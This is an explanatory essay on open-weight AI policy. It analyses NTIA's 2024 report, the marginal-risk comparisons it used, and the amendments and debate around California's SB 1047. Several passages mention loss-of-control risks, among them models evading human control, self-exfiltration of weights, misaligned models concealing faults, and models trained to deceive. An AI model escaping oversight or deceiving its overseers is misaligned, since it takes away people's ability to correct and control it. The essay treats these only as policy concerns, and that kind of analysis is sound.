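Suppose a company can publish a model now or spend a year on tests that will reveal whether it is dangerous. If the model is safe, waiting costs 10 units of lost benefit. If it is dangerous, publication causes 20 units of harm for every year that it adds to the model's availability. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous and *H* the total harm. Publishing now is better when

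(1 − *p*) × 10 > *p* × *H*,

or when *p* is below 10 / (10 + *H*).

| If the model is dangerous | Harm from publishing now | Publish now if the chance of danger is below |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can withdraw it after a year | 20 | 33% |
| Nobody can withdraw it, but an equally capable open model would have appeared in 18 months | 30 | 25% |
| Nobody can withdraw it, and no equal would have appeared for 10 years | 200 | 5% |

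Irreversibility matters a great deal in the last case, but much less in the second. If OpenAI was right that dangerous abilities spread anyway, publication makes the harm happen sooner, and the publisher is responsible only for the extra months of harm. The value of *p* also can't be determined from the table, and OpenAI itself wrote that there wasn't yet enough evidence about catastrophic risks.

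Google and MIRI gave a reason why a test on release day can make a model look safer than it will be a year later. Models often improve after release as people find better ways to prompt them, fine-tune them or connect them to other software. Google cited research in which most such techniques improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Closed models improve in the same ways, so the marginal risk of open weights may not grow, but the developers of closed models can respond.

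Waiting has drawbacks too. It helps only if someone learns something in the meantime, and MIRI doubted that reliable tests for autonomous systems existed. It may also do some permanent harm, because small companies that close for lack of a good model to build on won't reopen if the weights are published later.

Closed weights may also be leaked or stolen. MIRI mentioned the LLaMA leak and another from Mistral, and Google expected more attempts at theft as models became more powerful. A supporter of openness can reply that keeping weights private only delays their spread, which is a fair point about public leaks, since they have the same effect as publication. But LLaMA leaked after Meta had shared it with outside researchers, and MIRI noted that weights are safer when fewer places store them.

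A spy agency that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, so theft, unlike a public leak, gives the model to a government but not to amateurs. The possibility of theft therefore weakens Withers's argument the most and arguments about amateurs the least, since rival states are the most likely thieves. In MIRI's view, a single theft could cause a disaster, because the thief might be the careless host.

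## How the NTIA weighed the comments

NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024, four months after the comment period closed. The commenters had measured danger against different baselines, but NTIA applied one method to all their concerns. That method explains much of what NTIA counted and left out.

### Three comparisons

NTIA counted only marginal risks and benefits. Each had to meet three conditions:

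1. It is greater for open-weight models than for closed ones.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, including search engines and smaller AI models.
3. It comes from future open models and goes beyond what already released models pose or offer.

NTIA explained that the last condition matters most when a proposed policy would restrict weights, because a restriction does little about weights that are already public.

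NTIA said commenters generally agreed that marginal risk was the right approach, and quoted 17 of them. Most of the quoted passages compare open models with closed ones or with existing technology. NTIA seems to have added the separate comparison with earlier open releases itself, although a model that people can already download could count as existing technology.

The condition about smaller models was hard to reconcile with one of NTIA's few firm findings, that open models had increased the marginal risk of child sexual abuse material and of sexual images made without consent. As Hugging Face had pointed out, the models behind this material are small. They fall below the 10 billion parameters that NTIA treated as the minimum for a dual-use foundation model. On a strict reading of the condition, a harm that small models cause just as easily doesn't count as marginal risk. NTIA included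 it anyway, by extrapolating from small models to large ones. In the same chapter, NTIA also quoted the definition of marginal risk from Kapoor and colleagues, which covers only intentional misuse, although its own definition has no such limit.

### Five small steps

Comparing a new model with those already released has a less obvious flaw. Suppose criminals break into 10 hospital networks a year, and an official will restrict a new open model only if it adds more than 20 break-ins a year. Five companies then release open models one after another, each slightly better at hacking than the last. Closed models have strong safeguards and add no break-ins.

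| Release | Break-ins a year afterwards | Added since the previous release | Added since before the first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Second | 40 | 15 | 30 |
| Third | 55 | 15 | 45 |
| Fourth | 70 | 15 | 60 |
| Fifth | 85 | 15 | 75 |

No release adds more than 15 break-ins to the number before it, so the official never acts, and break-ins rise from 10 a year to 85. An official who compared each model with the situation before the first release would have stopped the second release. The order of release matters too. If the last company had published its model before the others, that model would have added as many as 75 break-ins at once, and the official would have restricted it.

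The comparison is correct for the fifth model alone. Nobody can withdraw the first four, so restricting the fifth prevents only 15 break-ins. But repeating the comparison at every release misses the total increase. NTIA's wording leaves some room for a better approach, because it refers to restricting a "specific future set" of models. An official who expected all five releases and judged them together would count 75 added break-ins. This requires predicting releases that companies may not have announced, however, and NTIA gave no rule for deciding which models belong in a set.

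NTIA added the caveat that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another unsafe open model, and that governments and companies should manage the risks of both open and closed models. Suppose a sixth company publishes a model exactly as good at hacking as the fifth company's. Its marginal risk is roughly zero, but under the caveat publishing it may still be unwise. NTIA didn't explain how an official should count this, so the caveat doesn't change the result of the test.

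NTIA also acknowledged that most research covers models that are already public, and that the evidence needed to justify a restriction might appear only after release. By then, the released model is part of the baseline for judging the next one.

### What happened to loss of control

NTIA's glossary included the executive order's full definition of a dual-use foundation model, with its example about evading human control. In an endnote, NTIA called this risk "as-yet speculative". It argued that loss of control would probably require abilities beyond those of known systems, as well as more permissions and resources than AI systems then had. AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions, could not yet do complex or open-ended tasks on their own. NTIA concluded that it could not yet "meaningfully discuss these risks in greater depth".

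In the same endnote, NTIA acknowledged that open weights matter here, because people can strip out safeguards and give a model more permissions than its developer intended. This is close to MIRI's account of the careless host. But NTIA cited no comments in the note, only a CSET explainer and an academic survey of agents. It didn't cite MIRI's comment anywhere in the report.

In the chapter on public safety, NTIA then discussed two risks, CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Its reason for setting loss of control aside would have excluded weapons too, because it found that no current model, open or closed, helped with them more than the internet did. NTIA may have treated weapons differently because researchers had already tested whether models help with them, including in the RAND study it cited, which gave it evidence to discuss.

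Control comes up again in a few places:

- **Safety research.** Among the benefits of open weights, NTIA wrote that open models would probably help researchers with future alignment problems. It warned that some developers might ignore good safety practice and that malicious people could make highly capable AI harder to control. The footnote to this warning cites a study of language models trained to deceive and guidance from the testing organisation METR on how later improvements add to a model's abilities. It cites no comments.
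- **The summary of risks and benefits.** NTIA asked whether open weights help safety research more than they create "new misuse or control risks", and left the question unanswered.
- **The recommendations.** NTIA suggested that the government track how well agents can manipulate their surroundings. It also wanted research on "risks of human deception", which could mean models that deceive people or people who use models to deceive each other.
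- **An endnote on free speech.** NTIA wrote that a restriction based on a model's proven ability to evade human control would face fewer legal challenges than one based on expressive activity.

In the endnote on free speech, NTIA gave an example of a restriction that would be easier to defend in court. Surprisingly, the example concerned the danger it had declined to examine.

In its warning about alignment, NTIA also attributes loss of control to careless developers or malicious users and leaves out models that pursue their own goals. It therefore treats misalignment partly as a problem that open weights help to solve and partly as a kind of misuse.

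In its response to the inquiry, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency distinguished harms that the people deploying a model intend from harms they don't want. The second category could have included harm from a misaligned model, even one deployed by a careful hospital. But NTIA used the distinction only for accidental security holes, and said that unwanted harms are easier to prevent. This is reasonable for a familiar software fault, but less so for a fault that the model conceals.

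NTIA left the subject out even though commenters had raised it. Google had named deception and self-replication among its concerns. NTIA cited Google several times, but on the dangers of open models it quoted Google's warning about deepfakes, disinformation and malicious services. It also cited CAIP for an estimate of how far open models lagged behind closed ones, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, for the point that openness is a matter of degree.

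### Where the other concerns went

NTIA spread the remaining concerns over several chapters.

| Concern | Where NTIA mainly discussed it | How NTIA treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Public safety and societal risks | A risk |
| Recall | Background | A property of published weights, and a reason to act before release |
| Scrutiny | Public safety | A benefit |
| Concentration | Competition | Something that open weights may reduce, to an uncertain extent |
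| Rival states | Geopolitics | A risk, with American influence abroad as the matching benefit |

NTIA agreed with the cautious commenters that releasing a model's weights is practically irreversible. It gave the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral published through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. But NTIA didn't treat the inability to recall a model as a harm in itself. It didn't try to estimate how often developers need to withdraw a model or how many users install a corrected version.

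NTIA gave more credit to the argument that open weights allow outside scrutiny. It wrote that access to weights isn't enough for exhaustive testing but is necessary for most useful testing. In an endnote, it cited two commenters, RAND and Anthony Barrett, who argued that controlled access to models could provide many of the same research benefits. NTIA's conditions apply to benefits as well as risks, so if outsiders can examine closed models just as deeply, scrutiny is no longer a marginal benefit of publishing weights. NTIA also recommended giving independent researchers access to some closed models, which would weaken one of the main arguments for publication if the access went deep enough.

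The chapter on competition compares public and private spending on AI. A government task force had requested $2.6 billion over six years for a national AI research resource, or about $430 million a year. NTIA estimated that Meta would spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024 alone. It concluded that open weights would probably have little effect on the market for the most advanced models, though they could help companies that build products on open models. It also warned that open weights could make the industry look more competitive than it is. In the executive summary, however, NTIA went further than the chapter supports, writing that open models "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers".

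NTIA treated concentration as a matter of competition, so it wrote about market share, barriers to entry and the cost of switching suppliers. It said little about the fear that whoever controls the best AI could gain political power.

In its chapter on rival states, NTIA largely accepted Withers's argument that open weights could undercut controls on chip exports, and cited his evidence that Chinese laboratories had learned from Llama. It also used OpenAI's account of state-linked hackers, which OpenAI had presented as an argument for controlling access. NTIA noted that the hackers had used closed models, and took this to suggest that adversaries might do so even when open ones were available. The two points are compatible, since OpenAI had described the models involved as leading ones at the time, and hackers may prefer the best tool.

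Putting a risk and its matching benefit in one chapter makes some comparisons easier, such as cyberattacks against cyber defence, or biased decisions against research on bias. But NTIA said it couldn't settle even these comparisons, and it ended the analysis with a list of open questions. Most of the questions fall within one chapter. The exception is how to weigh the other considerations against sexual images of children and of people who haven't consented.

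None of the questions covers whether a less concentrated market would be worth a higher risk of biological attack, or how much the ability to recall a model is worth. Officials would need to settle both before deciding whether to restrict weights. No commenter had supplied a common measure, and NTIA thought marginal risks would be extremely difficult to quantify even if it could predict exactly how well future models would perform. Still, the separate chapters made it easy to miss that the hardest comparisons were absent.

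### Monitoring instead of restriction

NTIA considered three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring. It said the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024), issued the same day, was more favorable to openness and presented the recommendations as support for making the key components of powerful models widely available.

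NTIA rejected a ban partly because it would cut off evidence about open models, which officials and researchers gather by watching what people do with them. NTIA recognized that this meant learning from releases that nobody can undo. Its solution was to monitor closed models as well. Open models tend to reach the same abilities months or years later, so tests of the best closed models could give early warning. NTIA also wanted the government to decide which models developers should test before publishing the weights, which partly met requests from OpenAI and MIRI.

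NTIA called the delay between closed and open models the "policymaking runway". *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a web version of part of NTIA's report, gives several estimates of the delay. CAIP put it at about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI said open developers had taken about 28 months to approach GPT-2 but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta said no general estimate was possible. NTIA's inquiry took nine months from the executive order to the report, and it produced only advice. If the delay is eight months, a nine-month process that began when a closed model showed a dangerous ability would end after an open model had it too.

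Officials would monitor a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, they would choose indicators, set a threshold for each, and prepare possible responses. Indicators could be technical, such as a model's racial bias, or social, such as how many people use a system or how easy it is to buy dangerous materials.

NTIA gave one worked example, in which a person in the United States uses a model to make a weapon. The example has two indicators. The first is the expertise needed to make the weapon with the model's help, which ranges from a doctorate to the knowledge of an average adult. The second is the source of the materials, which ranges from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. If the task takes a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the government does nothing. If someone with a master's degree could do it with materials from a specialist supplier that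 faces no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If an average adult could do it, the government should consider restricting models even when the materials are heavily regulated.

This design avoids the problem of the five small steps because the indicators measure how easy the weapon has become to make, not how much the latest model contributed. If five releases each lower the required expertise a little, the agency will still notice when a hobbyist can make the weapon. But NTIA also wrote that the government should consider intervening when marginal risks substantially outweigh marginal benefits. An agency that applied this test to the fifth release alone would miss the combined effect of all five. NTIA did not say which approach should prevail, and it described the example as an illustration.

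NTIA offered no similar example for loss of control, rival states or concentration. It admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively, so its plan depended on hiring experts and building that capacity.

### Reception and fate of the plan

Prem Trivedi, who had co-written the Open Technology Institute's comment, welcomed the report on the day it appeared. In the institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024), he praised the report's attention to marginal risk, which the comment had asked for, and said that collecting and evaluating evidence was the right starting point.

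Commenters who had urged caution got less of what they wanted. NTIA wrote that restrictions should require significant evidence of risk, which puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, whereas MIRI had wanted to put it on the developer. The early-warning indicators did resemble the forecasting that CAIP had recommended. The government also kept the option of restricting weights later, though the value of that option depended on whether anyone did the monitoring.

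NTIA addressed the plan to the federal government as a whole, without setting a deadline or naming an agency to keep the list of risks. The plan also relied on Executive Order 14110, which required some developers to report their safety test results and had started a drive to hire AI specialists. President Trump rescinded the order less than six months after the report came out.

It is unclear whether any agency later carried out the plan. The cyber tests under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 don't cover help with making weapons, the only risk for which NTIA had outlined how monitoring would work.

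## What SB 1047 required of developers who publish weights

While NTIA was deciding to monitor open models rather than restrict them, California legislators were writing binding rules for developers. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it on 21 May, according to Orrick (2024). Legislators amended the bill ten times before both houses approved the final text in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

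No draft set separate limits on open-weight models, so the bill's effect on them would have depended on general clauses, most of which changed several times. Four versions show the main changes: the February draft, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) as amended on 5 June, the amendments proposed on 18 June in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), and the California Legislature's final text.

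| | 7 February | 5 June | 18 June proposals | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Over 10^26 operations in training, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | The same, plus heavily fine-tuned versions of covered models | The same, but the fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million |
| When a fine-tuned copy stops being a derivative | Never | Above 25% of the original training compute | At 3 × 10^25 operations | At 3 × 10^25 operations, if the cost exceeds $10 million |
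| Copies that a full shutdown must stop | All copies held by "a person" | Copies held by the developer or a computing cluster, except under standard licences | Copies the developer controls | Copies the developer controls |
| Standard the developer must meet | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a dangerous capability | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |

### Which models the bill covered

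The February version of SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model with similar performance. The second test addressed a weakness of fixed compute thresholds that MIRI also pointed out to NTIA. The 16 April text tied this test to what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024, so the bill would have covered a model trained with less compute once it reached that level of performance.

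The June draft dropped the performance test and added the $100 million minimum. This protected small companies, but training cost doesn't measure danger. A developer that trained an equally capable model for $40 million would have had no duties under the bill, whether or not it published the weights.

The Assembly committee also pointed out that if models trained with 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and proved dangerous, legislators would have to amend the law to cover them. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute threshold, but only the legislature could change the dollar amount, apart from adjustments for inflation.

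The committee estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the compute needed for coverage. The largest version of Llama 3.1 used less than two-fifths of that threshold. The bill was therefore about future open models, like most of the cautious comments to NTIA.

### Harm by people and harm by models

The dangers were in the definition of "critical harm", which at first pointed to a list of "hazardous capabilities". In the final text there were four kinds:

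- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which the model conducts or gives precise instructions for
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
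- other grave harms of comparable severity

The weapons clause covers misuse, and the cyber clause mostly does too, though a model could conduct an attack that nobody asked for. The third clause covers misalignment. In June the committee limited it to serious or violent felonies, and the final text widened it to any crime in the state's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Legislators based the test on whether the same conduct by a human would be a crime, without requiring proof that the model itself had intended anything.

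The February draft barred developers from training a model if there was an unreasonable risk that "an individual, or the covered model itself" would cause a critical harm. The corresponding clause on release mentioned only an individual. Read literally, it covered only misuse, though a misaligned model can also do harm after release. The committee's June amendments removed this distinction with a test of whether the model could "cause or enable" a critical harm.

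The early drafts also had a test of marginal risk, under which a capability counted as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. Wiener and the bill's sponsors meant to exempt information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee pointed out that the test might also exempt a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its builder could just as easily have picked up a knife. The test was designed for cases where a person seeks a model's help, and it gave an absurd result when the model itself did the harm.

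The committee therefore replaced the test with an exclusion for harm caused by information that was already publicly accessible. It admitted that this was imperfect, partly because the information online might have come from another advanced AI. The final text excluded only information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model or a derivative of one. A company couldn't excuse a new open model by pointing out that an earlier covered model gave the same instructions, an excuse that NTIA's comparison with already released models would have allowed. Open models below the threshold still counted as other sources.

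The committee's examples of harm from open-source AI were deepfake pornography and targeted propaganda, neither of which would ordinarily have been a critical harm under the bill. In summarising the bill's purpose, the committee instead quoted a letter from AI company employees about loss of control that could end in human extinction.

The bill separately defined the "safety incidents" that a developer had to report within 72 hours. These included a model acting without a user's request, the failure of important controls, and the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of its weights. That phrase covers thieves, careless employees and perhaps a model copying itself out, which MIRI had called self-exfiltration, but it doesn't cover deliberate publication. In the final version, an incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a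 critical harm.

The bill addressed concentration and scrutiny by means other than open weights. It proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, and early drafts required developers that sold access to covered models to publish uniform prices. The final text kept a plan for CalCompute but dropped the pricing rule. It also required annual outside audits and the publication of safety protocols, with some redactions. The audits and protocols would have given outsiders information about closed models without releasing the weights.

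### Full shutdown

Every version of the bill required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly before it began training a model. The February version defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, including all copies and derivatives, on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". It defined a person as any individual, company or other non-governmental group. Read literally, this included a stranger who had downloaded the weights.

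Developers couldn't safely rely on a narrower reading in which "a person" meant whoever was carrying out the shutdown. On the literal reading of the February draft, a company that published a covered model would have broken the law as soon as someone downloaded a copy, unless it had first certified the model as safe. To certify a model, the company had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, even after others modified it.

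On 5 June legislators replaced "a person" with the model's developer or the operator of a computing cluster. They also excluded models available under a licence that the licensor neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately. An open-source licence fits that description, since anyone may accept it on the same terms. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, complained that the exclusion was hard to interpret.

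The Assembly committee proposed a simpler rule that required a developer to be able to shut down training, the covered model, and any derivatives the developer controlled. It told the open-source community to "rest easy" because downloaded models wouldn't contain a permanent kill switch. The shutdown capability could be part of the hardware that a developer used to train or run the model. The proposal was still ambiguous because the limit to what the developer controlled applied only to derivatives. The final text applied that limit to the covered model too.

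The company in the earlier example learns, after 100,000 downloads, that an odd phrase makes its model help people break into hospital networks. If the model is large enough for the bill to cover, the final text requires the company to be able to turn off its own service. The company can comply fully with this duty while the 100,000 downloaded copies keep running, and people can still use them to attack hospitals.

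One partial exception was that the operator of a computing cluster had to be able to shut down the machines of any customer that used enough computing power to train a covered model, including machines that only ran one. This could have stopped a downloaded copy on a very large rented cluster, but not a copy on someone's own hardware or one run by a customer too small to trigger the rule.

The final text also required developers to take into account that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. A power company that depends on a closed model could have its operations disrupted if the developer turns the model off, whereas one that runs its own copy would be unaffected. Legislators seem to have recognised that a shutdown can itself cause harm. This is a point in favour of open weights, which they left developers to weigh.

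### Duties before release

A developer couldn't shut down copies of a model that others had downloaded, so the bill's effect on open weights depended mostly on what it required developers to do before publication. The table shows which duties in the final text extended to those downloaded copies.

| Duty | Danger it addresses | Does it extend to downloaded copies? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the model against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification | Theft and misuse | No, only to derivatives the developer controls |
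| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | Any danger discovered later | No |
| Test for critical harm, including the risk from later modifications | Misuse and misalignment | Yes |
| Take reasonable care to put safeguards in place | Misuse and misalignment | Yes |
| Take reasonable care to make the model's actions traceable to it | Misuse and misalignment | Yes, as far as reasonably possible |
| Not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Misuse and misalignment | Yes |
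| Report safety incidents | Misuse and misalignment | Probably only if the incident also affects the developer's own model |

The difference comes from the word "derivative". An unmodified copy of a covered model counted as a derivative, and so did most modified copies. Where the bill limited a duty to derivatives the developer controlled, the duty didn't apply to downloaded copies. The duties on testing, safeguards and release had no such limit, so a developer had to consider what strangers might do with downloaded copies.

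Earlier drafts exempted derivatives from most of the bill. The committee noticed that a developer could train a model, copy it to different machines and claim that the copy was an exempt derivative. It closed the loophole by making the developer responsible for the model and its derivatives.

The committee also abolished the certificate of safety, by then called a "limited duty exemption". Developers were supposed to decide whether a model qualified before training it, and the Chamber of Commerce had objected that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Without the exemption, every covered model needed a risk assessment, but before publishing the weights a company now had to show that its model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm, instead of showing that it was nearly harmless.

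Amendments lowered the bill's standard of proof in stages. The bill first required the developer to exclude the possibility of danger. In June it required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. From August it required reasonable care, and a court would have considered, among other things, how the developer's safety protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reported that some advocates thought this change helped water down the bill.

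That comparison might have been awkward for companies that publish weights. Most developers of similarly powerful models were likely to keep them closed, and could cite monitoring, account bans and rapid fixes as precautions. A company that published its weights would have had to show that its precautions were reasonable without any of these. The bill didn't make open release negligent in itself, and a model incapable of critical harm needed no monitoring to be safe. But the closer an open model came to being capable of such harm, the more its developer's case would have depended on the quality of its tests.

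The final text also voided any contract term that made others take on a developer's liability for breaking the law in exchange for access to its products. A developer could still forbid dangerous uses in its licence, but could not make downloaders liable for its own failure to take care. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first offence and up to 30 per cent for a later one. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million, in addition to any damages.

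In July, Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that the bill's ban on risky models covered commercial and public use but didn't mention in-house use. The final text applied the ban to any use beyond training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law, so it also covered unreleased models. This change fits a concern about misalignment, since a model that its developer can't control may do harm without leaving the company.

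### When fine-tuning changes who is responsible

Fine-tuning may make a safe published model dangerous, so legislators had to decide when the original developer stops being responsible for the result. The February draft set no limit, so a copy that someone had trained for longer than the original developer had would still have counted as a derivative of the original. The 5 June draft set the limit at 25 per cent of the original training compute, and the committee replaced this with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. Beyond that limit, whoever fine-tuned the model became the developer of a new covered model.

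The fixed limit is 30 per cent of the original compute ("nearly 1/3" in the committee's words) for a model trained with 10^26 operations, and 3 per cent for one trained with 10^27.

The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against so much further training. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. At about 2,048 tokens each, 100 examples come to roughly 200,000 tokens. For comparison, the committee used a figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's training, which came from a leak posted on Twitter in 2023 and which the committee warned might not be entirely reliable.

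Suppose a model just at the bill's threshold was trained on 13 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning takes about as many operations per token as the original training, so the figures compare as follows:

| | Tokens | Operations | Cost, if the original training cost $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 13 trillion | 10^26 | $100 million |
| Limit of the original developer's responsibility | 3.9 trillion | 3 × 10^25 | $30 million |
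| Fine-tuning that begins to change behaviour | 200,000 | 1.5 × 10^18 | About $1.50 |

The original developer would have been responsible for fine-tuning on up to 19.5 million times as many tokens as it takes to start changing the model's behaviour. If the leaked figure were ten times too high, the limit would still be about 2 million times as many.

Fine-tuning on so few examples may remove a model's refusals, but adding a dangerous ability is much harder, so the calculation doesn't show that $1.50 of fine-tuning could make every published model capable of causing a catastrophe.

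A lower limit wouldn't have solved the problem either. If responsibility had passed to the user at 200,000 tokens, a hospital that adapted a model to its medical notes would have become a developer with duties meant for the largest AI companies. A criminal who removed the model's refusals would also have become a developer, but would have ignored those duties. The company that published the weights would no longer have been responsible for the modification that was easiest to foresee. The committee left the limit high and proposed that a state agency revise it from 2027 as evidence accumulated.

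In August Wiener amended the bill to exempt anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing power to fine-tune a covered model. That person would not be a developer and would have no obligations, according to the bill campaign's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. No agency could lower that amount. If someone fine-tuned an open model that others had already fine-tuned by an unknown amount, only that person's own computing would count toward the $10 million.

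At the prices in the table, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, so anyone who reached the compute limit would already have spent more than the new $10 million minimum. The minimum therefore changed nothing immediately, but it mattered for later years, when an agency might have set a lower compute limit, because anyone who spent less than $10 million still would not have counted as a developer.

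The drafters also added the new $10 million minimum to the definition of a derivative, so that a fine-tuned copy seemed to count as one only if the fine-tuning cost more than that. Taken literally, the $1.50 modification would not have produced a derivative, and the original developer might have argued that it had no duty to guard against harm from that copy. This was probably a drafting error. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the more natural reading, that a fine-tuned copy remains a derivative until the cost of fine-tuning reaches the threshold.

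The error might not have helped the developer much. The final text separately required the developer to test for the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, however little those modifications cost. The tests could take safeguards into account "as appropriate", which for a closed model could include filters and monitoring that the developer runs. A developer that published weights could hardly count a safeguard that anyone can remove for a few dollars.

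## What supporters and opponents of SB 1047 thought the danger was

NTIA's commenters answered a list of questions, but the people who fought over SB 1047 in the summer of 2024 wrote letters, op-eds and blog posts about whatever they thought mattered most. Their omissions are therefore slightly better evidence of which dangers they had in mind.

### Dangers the supporters named

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection discussed loss of control most openly. It began its June analysis with the AI employees' warning about human extinction, and called the amended bill "a strong framework for effective oversight" in the face of that danger. It also quoted the 2023 statement in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

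Yet the committee didn't connect this danger to open weights. When it discussed open-source models, it weighed the risk of misuse against the benefit of outside scrutiny, noting that independent experts can't examine the inner workings of closed models. Unlike MIRI, it didn't describe a published model escaping from a careless host.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill. In the passage that the committee printed, one of them, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, warned that without a law Californians' safety "could be imperiled" and national security seriously harmed, but didn't say by whom or how. Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* describes a public event where Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, another sponsor, was more specific. He said developers would test for a few extreme risks, such as making bioweapons much easier to develop or helping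 with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Critics wanted the bill to focus on how people use models. Kagan replied that the acts the bill aimed to prevent were already illegal, but that this wouldn't stop a terrorist organisation, and that prosecution comes too late for some harms.

Senator Wiener, the bill's author, talked more about who it covered than about what it would prevent. At the same event, he stressed that it applied only to the "absolute largest models". He also valued open models for widening access to AI and encouraging innovation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

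On 7 August Bengio, Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in support of the bill. In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called it a bare minimum and warned of "severe risks posed by the next generation of AI", a phrase that fits misuse and loss of control equally well.

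Bengio was clearer in a Fortune op-ed the following week, *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), which Wiener's office helped to arrange. He described an open model that people were using on a massive scale to make child sexual abuse material, against the developer's terms of use. The model was out, he wrote, and "we can never go back". SB 1047 would not have prevented that release, since no open model had yet reached its compute threshold, but Bengio used the example to show that a released model can't be recalled. He expected much more capable models and thought legislators should act before anyone published them.

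### Harm from the bill itself

Opponents wrote mostly about the harm they expected the bill to do. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), whose funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, did name weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks in its letter to Wiener of 2 August. But it argued that existing law already criminalises them, so a law aimed at AI would bring "little marginal benefit". It was comparing the bill with what the state could already punish, whereas NTIA's commenters had mostly asked what a criminal could do without the weights. Kagan had already answered the argument about existing law, so on misuse at least, the two sides were addressing the same point.

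Andreessen Horowitz also argued that large companies could afford the bill's legal costs while start-ups and open-source projects could not, and that regulators and the public could evaluate open models more easily.

Several opponents thought the power to shut down a model was itself a danger. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that hackers could exploit a kill switch much as they exploit backdoors in encryption, and that start-ups could suddenly lose a model if the Attorney General had it shut down. The trade association NetChoice feared that competitors would use kill switches against open-source developers. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in a Fortune op-ed of 6 August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone might delete.

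Li wanted the law to address bias and deepfakes. She didn't discuss weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so her op-ed doesn't show whether she thought them unlikely or merely less urgent. She also worried about universities. She acknowledged that their own models fell below the threshold, but academics study the models that companies publish and would lose out if companies stopped publishing the largest ones.

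The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM backed, argued in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that access to weights helps people find vulnerabilities in both open and closed models. It asked legislators to focus on applications that pose high risks to public safety, but didn't say which those were.

The evidence about some prominent opponents is too thin to apply the reading test. Meta told Wiener that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development and deployment, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. This concern is about business conditions, although Meta had told NTIA that openness also makes products safer. Andrew Ng, the former head of Google Brain, told Fortune (2024) that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI but that SB 1047 wasn't one of them. Fortune also lists Yann LeCun among the critics but doesn't give his reasons. It is a fair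 guess that he was concerned about scrutiny, since he had signed Mozilla's joint statement.

### Releasing a model and deploying it

Jeremy Howard, who had co-written an early paper on fine-tuning language models, made a careful argument about open weights in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024). He distinguished releasing a model from deploying it, neither of which the bill defined. Releasing a model means giving its weights and code to someone else, while deploying it means running it in a system that takes requests and produces results, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly deploy models without releasing them.

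Howard printed the first ten weights of a Llama 3 model to show that weights do nothing until someone runs them. He argued that harm comes only with deployment, so the law should regulate deployed systems, including those a company runs in-house, and not the release of weights. An inspector can test a deployed system together with its filters, monitoring and human oversight.

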